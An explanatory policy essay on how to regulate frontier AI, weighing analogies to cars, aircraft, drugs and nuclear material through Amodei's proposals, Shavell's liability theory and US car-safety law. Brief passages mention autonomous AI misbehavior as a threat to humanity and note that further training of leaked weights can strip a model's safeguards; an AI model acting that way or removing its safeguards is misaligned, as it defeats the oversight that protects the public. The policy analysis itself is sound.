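# Regulating Frontier AI Like Aircraft, Cars, Drugs or Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material: How to Choose

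## The decision and the four comparisons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Governments have to decide how strictly to regulate it, and their advisers tend to compare it to something the state already regulates: cars, aircraft, drugs or weapons-grade nuclear material. Each comparison implies a way of regulating AI. People who compare AI to drugs, for example, are already partly arguing that a regulator should approve it before sale.

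Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used all four comparisons in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that the best analogy for now was to cars, airplanes or drugs, technologies that a modern economy needs but that are "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He concluded that frontier AI models should go through testing and auditing, as airplanes do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. These rules would apply to his own company and its rivals. He added that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and pose "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety".

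### Two kinds of danger

A danger to public safety may cause very great harm, but society survives it and can correct its rules afterwards. A danger to humanity could kill or permanently disempower most people, after which no correction is possible. Amodei doesn't define the two terms, but his examples roughly fit these definitions. He mentions biological weapons that could threaten millions, and autonomous misbehavior by AI that in extreme cases could threaten humanity. A footnote makes the distinction somewhat less clear. It gives severe biological risk as an example of a risk that might call for harsher measures, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. Biological weapons can apparently belong in either category, depending on how far the harm would spread and whether anyone could stop it.

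Both ideas were in circulation by 2023. That year, *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models by dangerous capabilities that could pose severe risks to public safety. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate hearing that July, Amodei listed a "threat to humanity as a whole" among the long-term risks and thought it best to approach such risks indirectly, using nearer ones as practice. He had also signed a one-sentence public statement, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

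In 2026, Amodei argued against regulating for the graver danger yet, because of what he thinks would have gone wrong with an earlier law. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, because under a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law. So he wants rules for the dangers now emerging, plus groundwork for a faster response later.

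This is a good argument about dangers to public safety, where lawmakers can learn from a disaster or a near miss. It is weaker for a danger to humanity, because the plan then works only if clear warnings come well before the harm and governments act on them in time. Amodei begins the same essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition.

### Where a rule could attach

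A company trains a model by running a learning program over enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

The computing power spent on training is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Lawmakers can use this measure to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model, such as 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). These thresholds become outdated. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a system's power is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and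 that algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. A compute threshold counts only the operations the chips perform, so as algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same ability while staying under a fixed threshold.

Release means letting people outside the company use the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, so they can still change or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can start before release or happen without it.

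The law could therefore regulate training, possession of the weights, release or use. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three problems that favor different choices. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a reason to test during training. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, which is a reason to check it beforehand. Capabilities also spread, so someone else may soon run a similar model without the safeguards, which is a reason to control who holds the weights.

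Some industries are routinely regulated before they sell anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that in the United States, a company needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to test-fly a new aircraft, and permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and operate a test reactor. It treats both as imperfect precedents for AI, because the harm from an accident with either usually stays more local than the harm from a toxic chemical in the air or water. In 2023, Amodei asked for tests at regular checkpoints during training. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that by November 2026, Amodei wanted governments to be able to block training and internal deployment as well as release.

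Possession matters because a model can be stolen before it is released, and a release rule does nothing to prevent that. Amodei's testimony describes three ways a malicious group could obtain a model: building one from scratch, stealing one from a company's servers, or repurposing a powerful open one.

Others would regulate how people use the model rather than the model itself. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM called AI "just a tool" and urged Congress to write rules for specific uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). This works well for a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital that sorts patients, because regulators know who the user is and the user has something to lose. It does much less to stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, because that person is already breaking the law.

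### The levels of regulation

The level of regulation is how early and how strongly the state intervenes. As the level rises, the burden of proof moves from the public to the maker.

| Level | What happens | Burden of proof | What stands for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Courts make the maker pay for damage | The injured person must prove a case | Consumer apps |
| Disclosure | The maker publishes its safety tests and reports incidents | Nobody has to prove safety | Packaged food with a nutrition label |
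| Self-certification with recall | The maker declares that the product meets the rules and sells it; the regulator checks later | The state must show a defect | Cars |
| Certification or approval before release | A regulator has to agree first | The maker must show safety | Aircraft and drugs |
| Licensed possession | The state decides who may hold the thing at all, and inspects the holders | The would-be holder must qualify | Weapons-grade nuclear material |
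| Prohibition | Nobody may make or hold it | No proof is enough | Biological weapons |

A government can use several of these approaches together. A carmaker certifies its own cars, recalls them when they turn out to be faulty, and can still lose a lawsuit. Amodei wants a similar combination for AI. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), he argues that regulation should add to liability, not replace it. Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives do not line up. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit counts least for the largest disasters, and if the harm endangers humanity, there may be no court left to hear the case.

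Disclosure lets outsiders see what the developer knows, but on its own it leaves the developer free to go ahead. Amodei describes the state laws that Anthropic backed in California, New York and Illinois as this kind of transparency legislation, and in his June 2026 essay he mainly argues that it is time to go beyond transparency.

The biggest increase in strictness is from self-certification to approval. A carmaker may sell until somebody finds a fault, while a drug company has to make its case before it can sell. The law paper *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) says that licensing makes an activity unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise, and it treats licensing and prohibition as two forms of the same thing. This view has some merit for frontier AI. If nobody yet knows what proof of safety would look like, a licence that requires such proof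 is effectively a ban.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) notes that licensing also faces practical obstacles. It needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria, and standards for evaluating products before they reach the market, which would take months if not years to set up. Licensing might also burden small developers most and concentrate the market in a few rich companies. The brief adds that many of these worries apply to registration, disclosure and auditing as well, so they do not by themselves favor a lower level.

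The rules for these industries differ in kind as well as in strictness, so the table is a little misleading in making the levels look like settings on a single dial. Car rules apply to a product that its maker vouches for. Under type certification, used for aircraft, a regulator approves a design and the manufacturer may then build copies of it. Under premarket approval, used for drugs, the maker may not sell a product until it has proved its case to the regulator. Material control, used for nuclear material, applies licensing, accounting and inspection to the substance itself, whatever its holder intends to do with it. Moving from aircraft rules to nuclear rules therefore changes what the state monitors. A nuclear-style rule could even be mild. For instance, a bare register of who holds the weights of the largest models would bother developers less than a strict version of aircraft certification.

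### Who has used which comparison

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hoped it would be like the printing press, but suggested licensing and testing models above a threshold of capabilities. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a power to recall flawed systems, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also came up as a model. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* called the whole idea terrible, arguing that licensing would slow innovation without reducing the risks much.

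OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-written by Altman, appeared six days later. It proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. People usually remember the proposal for its severity, but it also proposed exempting companies and open-source projects well below the threshold from licences and audits. It described the risks of the systems then on sale as comparable to those of other internet technologies. The nuclear comparison applied to future systems and helped justify regulating current ones lightly.

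In testimony two months later, Amodei was already comparing AI models to cars and airplanes, useful machines that can be lethal "if designed badly or misused". He asked that new models be required to pass safety tests before release, and conceded that the science of testing AI was far less developed than that of testing cars or airplanes. In his 2026 account of those years, he writes that Anthropic settled on transparency as the right approach for the time, but he doesn't mention his earlier request for required tests.

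Scholars have compared AI to nuclear technology especially often. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the comparison to discuss topics including international inspection, controlling advanced chips like fissile material, and deterrence between rival powers. The European Union's AI Act, she notes, instead took its approach from product safety law, which puts it closer to the regulation of cars and aircraft. Mukunda (2025), in *How to Regulate AI?*, chose airlines as the model and argued that badly designed AI could be very dangerous in critical applications even if the existential threat never comes. Researchers have also looked beyond these four industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that a study by Vermeer of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering found that each offers partial lessons for AI but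 no complete template.

Opponents of regulation have their own comparison. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that restricting AI "means restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei replied that a brain is just math too, and so is the whole universe (Fortune, 2024). His reply rebuts the argument about math, but Andreessen is still right that a rule on AI is a rule on software and chips, which people otherwise write and trade with few restrictions.

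By 2026 the drug comparison was in use at the White House. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes the economic adviser Kevin Hassett on releasing models once they are proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". That July the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, used the same comparison as a warning. By September Amodei had moved on to another precedent. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

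The Anthropic CEO's own stake in regulation drew criticism early. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, warned of regulatory capture, in which a dominant firm shapes the rules to protect itself. He argued that Anthropic can afford independent tests and compliance staff, while a ten-person start-up cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting a man set the pace of AI when his company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

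Miller's start-up is a poor example, because Anthropic's proposal covers only models above a compute threshold, and ten people are unlikely to train one of those. His argument is stronger for open models. A developer cannot take back published weights, so a regulator would have to be surer of such a model before its release, which would benefit companies that sell access from their own servers. Whether a model resembles an airplane or enriched uranium does not depend on who profits from the answer. Still, someone other than Amodei needs to check the evidence he cites, which in June 2026 was mainly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic built.

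## How to test whether a comparison holds

Readers can check a comparison like Amodei's without first deciding whether to trust him. An argument by analogy has four parts: a familiar case, a new case, some shared features, and a claim that those features are why the familiar rule works. The argument depends mostly on that last claim, which people usually leave out.

Badly designed aircraft and AI models can both kill many people. That is a good reason to want some rule, but it doesn't help a legislator choose which one, because dams, drugs and nuclear weapons can also kill many people, and governments regulate those in very different ways. Someone who wants to certify AI models like aircraft has to explain why certification works for aircraft. Perhaps it works because inspectors can test a design, and every copy then behaves much like the one they tested. The next step is to check whether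 this is also true of AI models, because the comparison fails if it isn't.

An unremarkable similarity can matter more than a striking one. Cars and chatbots have little in common, but a recall rule depends on the maker being able to fix the product after selling it, and that may be possible for both.

The debate over publishing AI models that could be misused shows how the missing claim can make an argument fail. Computer security researchers disclose the software flaws they find, which has traditionally helped defenders repair them. Some people concluded that openness would help defenders against AI misuse too. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that disclosure helps because software is fairly easy to patch. A patch may be very costly or impossible when an AI system exploits weaknesses in society, such as people's tendency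 to believe a convincing fake.

### What analogies do to policy

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a judge, a nuclear weapon and the new electricity. Each draws attention to some problems and away from others. In his example from data regulation, people who call data the new oil tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it. Those who compare it to sunlight want everyone to share it, and those who compare it to labor want rights for the people who produce it.

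He warns that a single analogy hides other possible analogies, that it may leave out an important trait or invent one, and that it can keep people from studying the technology on its own terms. A poor analogy or definition does longer-lasting damage once it is in a statute. In the 1990s, for example, the United States set export thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if computers would hardly improve. Treating AI as a product has a similar weakness, because product safety law may not cover risks that arise while a company is developing a model.

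Maas doesn't choose a best analogy. He thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for a metaphor used to explain AI to a newcomer. But an analogy used to justify a rule includes a claim about why the rule works, and that claim can be false.

In *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, the law professor Ellen Goodman examined comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and environmental pollution. She found limits in the analogies and suggested that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to any one. This is sensible advice, but a legislator still has to know which parts to borrow, and a failed comparison can help with that. Hatz notes that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself instructive.

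In the best-known experiment on whether analogies change people's minds, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave students a report on rising crime in a fictitious town. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. According to National Geographic's *Is Crime a Virus or a Beast?*, 56% of the students who read the virus version wanted more law enforcement and 44% wanted social reform. Support for enforcement was higher among those who read the beast version. When asked what had influenced them, only 3% mentioned the metaphor. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions.

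Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement whichever version they read. For AI, the nearest evidence is *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll in which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Some of that spread must come from differences between the policies themselves, since the lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models.

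None of these studies compared AI with a car or a drug, so they offer little direct evidence about the four comparisons. They suggest that framing can change the size of a majority, but they give less reason to think it can reverse one. Framing may influence judges and lawmakers more than voters, because extending an existing law by analogy is often easier than writing a new one. In the United States, for instance, a court may shield a chatbot's maker from liability for false statements if it likens the chatbot to a search engine, but it may not if it treats the chatbot as the author of those statements.

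### When regulation works better than lawsuits

The claim about why a rule works needs a theory behind it, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School supplied one for safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked when society should rely on lawsuits to make people careful and when the state should set safety requirements in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

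Liability has an advantage when a company understands its risks better than the state does, because the company can choose the precautions that fit its situation. This is the best argument for relying on liability for frontier AI, since developers usually know their models far better than any official does. The state can narrow the gap by hiring experts or, as in bank supervision, by placing staff inside the firm. The state also sometimes knows things that a company doesn't. For example, an intelligence agency may know better than a developer how many groups are trying to build a biological weapon.

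Ability to pay matters because, as Mowshowitz said, a company cannot lose more than it has. The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters because some harm is hard to trace or is spread over many victims. For example, an attacker might use several AI models and leave no record of which one made the attack possible.

The comparison of administrative costs is less clear-cut. Liability seems cheap when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year. But compensating people through lawsuits is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

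Shavell concluded that societies were broadly reasonable to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate large hazards to health and the environment directly. For frontier AI, the company's better knowledge favors liability, while its limited assets and the chance that it won't be sued favor regulation. Counting the factors on each side isn't enough to choose between liability and regulation, because one factor can matter much more than the rest.

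### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The company could pay at most $50 billion. A precaution that costs $200 million would eliminate the risk.

The precaution costs $200 million and is worth $1 billion to society, one thousandth of $1 trillion, so society would gain $800 million overall. But the company can lose only $50 billion, even if victims are certain to sue and win, so the precaution saves it one thousandth of that, or $50 million. A company that cares only about money will not spend $200 million to save $50 million.

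Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the general formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h. Let q be the chance of a lawsuit after harm and y the most the company can pay. The company minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

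| Case | Worth to society | Worth to the company | Is the $200 million precaution worthwhile for society? | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 billion | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Victims sue only half the time | $1 billion | $25 million | Yes | No |
| Harm is $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Company can pay $300 billion | $1 billion | $300 million | Yes | Yes |
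| Chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $5 million | No | No |

The $10 trillion case is the most important for frontier AI. Once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, a worse disaster gives the company no additional reason to avoid it. If the harm is human extinction, nobody can sensibly put a price on h, but the company still can't lose more than y.

The 1-in-10,000 case should worry supporters of regulation. In this example, the precaution is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A regulator who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000 will require a precaution that wastes money. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell these figures apart, and the example also assumes that someone has found a precaution that works.

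There are ways to repair liability before turning to direct regulation. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, discusses several:

- The state could charge a tax equal to the expected harm. Here that is $1 billion, which the company could afford, and it would gladly spend $200 million to avoid the tax. But the state would have to know the probability in advance.
- It could require insurance. This helps if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes and lower the premium for good ones. If the insurer cannot see them, compulsory insurance makes the company less careful. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the insurer might not be able to pay either.
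- It could bar companies with too little money from the activity, which would also keep out some whose work is worth the risk.
- It could threaten managers with prison, since a person with few assets at stake may still fear a criminal sentence.

A regulator could order the precaution, but in Shavell's model it cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer companies then spend too much on the precaution and more dangerous ones too little. This is a smaller problem if a rule covers only a few frontier developers, because officials could study each one separately.

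Combining regulation with liability is often best. Liability encourages the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires, so the state can set a somewhat lower standard than it would need without liability. This partly supports Amodei's view that regulation should add to liability. But in the model, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard when a company can pay for very little of the harm or is very unlikely to be sued. Lawsuits might therefore help deter an AI company from causing ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, but do almost nothing to deter it from risking a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

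Regulation does not have to reduce useful activity. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that uncertainty, but they would help AI developers only if they were reasonably clear.

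### Six questions for each comparison

Shavell's factors help to decide between liability and regulation. Choosing among kinds of regulation requires more detailed information, because recall, certification, approval and material control each depend on different facts. Six questions cover most of these facts.

1. Is there a definite thing to regulate? A regulator has to know where the product begins and ends. A file of model weights is definite enough, but *Beyond Training* points out that a model's abilities also depend on how people run it. They can let it make many attempts, give it more time to reason, or connect it to tools and a memory. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computing power afterwards. Responsibility is also hard to pin down. In AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview from the American Enterprise Institute,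 one worry is that no single provider controls everything from the borrowed software that goes into a model to the products that others build on it.

2. Can anyone measure safety before use? Approval makes sense only if test results predict what happens later. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that once developers start optimizing for a test score, the score becomes a worse measure of what it was supposed to track. A legal requirement to pass a particular test would give them a strong reason to do that.

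3. Can the maker withdraw the product? If so, a regulator can tolerate more uncertainty at the time of release. If not, almost all the checking has to happen beforehand. The answer differs between a model on a company's own servers and one whose weights are public.

4. Can society learn from accidents? This takes accidents that are small enough to survive, and people who report and investigate them. Dave and colleagues mention aviation and clinical trials as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep information reliable when private incentives would not.

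5. Do adversaries exploit it? A worn brake doesn't become more dangerous because the government publishes its brake test. A terrorist can study the safeguards on an AI model and look for a way around them. Someone with a copy of the weights can also train the model further, which *Beyond Training* says can remove the safeguards inside it.

6. Can the state detect evasion? If it can't, a strict rule mainly burdens companies that obey it. *Beyond Training* looked at twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while a model is running. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

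A "no" to one question shows which part of the familiar rule would stop working, but the rest of the comparison may still hold. For instance, if a company cannot withdraw a model, recall is useless, but testing before release may still help. If nobody can measure safety, requiring approval would amount to a ban, so a government that doesn't want a ban might instead control who holds the model. The answers can also change. Better tests would strengthen the comparison with aircraft, and if someone stole a model's weights, its maker might no longer be able to withdraw it.

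### Is AI more like electricity?

Christina Montgomery advised Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The favorite comparison for this approach is electricity. It is dangerous and goes into almost everything, and industrial countries never put all its uses under a single set of rules.

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) describes a hypothetical Department of Electricity, founded in 1900, with the impossible job of writing rules for houses, airplanes, telephones, toys and toasters. Governments instead put wiring rules into building codes and toaster rules into product safety law. The article contrasts this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946 to oversee every use of atomic energy. According to the article, many energy analysts blame the centralized authority of the commission and its successor for slowing the construction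 of nuclear power plants. Arkoudas makes a similar argument in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*. Critical software is already regulated industry by industry, and he thinks regulating all AI together makes as little sense as regulating all software together.

The argument against a single AI regulator is sound for most AI, such as the systems that banks and hospitals use. It is less persuasive against rules for frontier models, because those rules would not require one agency to supervise every product that uses AI. The question is whether a few very capable models need additional rules.

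Regulating electricity by use works because the current is much the same everywhere and the danger depends mostly on the wiring or the appliance, so a toaster's manufacturer can make it safe. A frontier model differs in ways that matter for this rule. If it can find serious flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen, it has that ability before anyone decides how to use it. A defect in the model can also reach a hospital, a bank and a government office at the same time, and perhaps none of them can find or repair it. If a model causes harm while its developer is using it internally, a sector regulator may have no outside use to oversee.

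*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a broader version of this reply, using the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. People who see AI only as a tool tend to favor liability and sector-specific rules, while those who see it as an actor notice effects that nobody can fully predict or trace to one person. One can accept the reply without seeing AI as an actor, since dangerous knowledge in a model is a problem even if the model never acts on its own initiative.

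AI companies already have to decide whether a new model is too capable to release, a decision with no real equivalent at a power company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that leading US labs have kept their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, and that they aren't required to.

The benefits of AI don't remove the objection to dangerous models. Bryson (2021) thinks the comparison with electricity is partly right, but argues that good applications do not cancel out bad ones. Even if nuclear power were perfectly clean and safe, governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons.

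Governments regulate power stations and the grid as well as appliances, and they are especially strict about nuclear power stations, even though these produce the same electricity as other stations. The comparison with electricity therefore allows for rules on both AI models and their uses. Rules on models should not be the only ones, because whether a loan system discriminates, for example, depends on the bank's data and decisions as well as on the model. Model rules should concentrate on abilities and defects that are dangerous across many uses, or that the people using the model cannot control.

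The Spectator Australia article admits that its advice would be wrong if machines turned against humanity, which it treats as closer to science fiction than to science. But the case for rules on models doesn't depend on that fear, because a model that gave many attackers the skills of a few experts would be enough to justify them.

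## Cars: self-certification, recall and liability

The comparison with cars implies lighter rules than the other three. A company in the United States can sell a new car without asking anyone's permission, but it must meet detailed federal standards. If the car proves dangerous, the company usually has to repair, at its own expense, every one it sold.

### How the US system works

Congress created this system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs it. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) describes most of the steps.

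1. NHTSA writes the standards. By law, each one has to be practicable, serve safety and use objective terms, so that a test can settle whether a vehicle passes.
2. The maker certifies its own vehicles by fixing a permanent label to each, stating that it meets every applicable standard. Under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 30115*, a maker may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that it is false or misleading.
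3. The maker starts selling. NHTSA buys some of the vehicles from dealers and tests them, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains, so the government's check comes when the public can already buy the car.
4. Evidence of defects comes in. Larger makers report to NHTSA every quarter on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, and drivers can complain to the agency directly. A maker that concludes its vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days.
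5. NHTSA investigates suspicious patterns. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a deeper engineering analysis within 18.
6. The maker recalls the vehicles, which means telling the owners and fixing the fault, usually for free. NHTSA can order a recall, but makers decide on most of them on their own, according to the law firm guide Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*.

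A car that meets every standard can still need a recall, and so can a part that no standard covers. This matters for AI because recall can work without a technical standard, as long as somebody can recognize an unreasonable danger.

Injured people can also sue the maker. Under the 1966 act, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a maker from ordinary liability, although the Supreme Court has blocked some suits that conflicted with a standard. Drivers are responsible for their own driving. The states license them, and nearly all states require them to carry insurance.

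The system depends heavily on makers being honest and NHTSA being alert. Takata, whose airbags could explode and spray metal at drivers, failed to tell NHTSA about the defect in time, and the recall eventually covered about 67 million airbags in the United States. NHTSA says its defects office has only a little over 90 staff. According to National Law Review, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency often did not record why it had decided against investigating an issue.

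### Europe approves cars before sale

In the European Union, a carmaker must first submit a type of vehicle to a national authority for approval. Testing organizations called technical services examine it on the authority's behalf. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the authority may grant approval only after verifying that the type meets the requirements. The carmaker can then build copies but must ensure they match the approved type.

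Europe tightened these rules after regulators discovered that some makers had installed "defeat devices", which changed how a car performed during tests. According to the European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2018), national authorities must now also test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The European Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, or up to €3 billion for 100,000 cars.

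Somebody who wants to regulate AI "like cars" could mean the American system or the European one, which are quite different. The European system is much closer to the rules for aircraft. In the rest of this section, "like cars" means the American system unless Europe is mentioned.

### What the standards achieved

When Congress passed the 1966 act, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the US. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, which is 80% lower.

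Regulation did not cause all of that decline. The rate was about 24 in the early 1920s and had fallen by more than three-quarters before any federal standards existed. Since then, many more people have begun wearing seat belts, and the IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, credits consumer crash ratings as well as federal standards for making cars safer.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. That probably overstates their effect, because the $17.3 trillion in benefits that NHTSA announced includes safety technology that carmakers installed voluntarily, and the count of lives probably does too. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, separated out the voluntary technology and attributed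 63% of the net benefits to the standards. Still, the technology cost only about $1 trillion over those 52 years, so the standards' benefits would exceed their costs even if NHTSA had overstated the benefits several times over.

More than 36,000 people died on American roads in 2025. Society tolerates that many deaths partly because they happen in separate crashes, and after each one it can still investigate what happened and improve the next car.

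### What driverless cars add

Driverless cars are the best test of whether this kind of learning works for AI software. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses crash reports required by NHTSA to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

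These are Waymo's own figures, though it publishes the data and the methods have gone through peer review. They cover city streets, not freeways. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of such crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Researchers at the IIHS independently reached a similar overall conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how they studied about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, but Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate.

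Rare harms take more miles to measure than common ones, and Waymo acknowledges that even 271 million miles is too few to judge deaths separately. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average car would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance. About one time in twenty, it would have none, just by luck.

Waymo's recalls are less encouraging than its crash rates. In December 2025 it recalled its software because robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses whose lights were flashing. Waymo said it had finished updating the cars by November 17, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

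Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already issued a recall over a similar problem earlier in the year (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Unlike replacing a faulty part, changing software that has learned to drive may not remove all of the bad behavior.

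Days before the recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department could do this because California requires a permit to operate driverless cars, just as it requires people to have a licence to drive. When the software is the driver, federal self-certification no longer covers everything the state wants to check. Some people cite Waymo as a success for light regulation, but it needed California's permission to carry passengers in its largest market.

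### The AI laws that come closest

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the nearest American equivalent for frontier AI. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts the main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

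The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for most reports.

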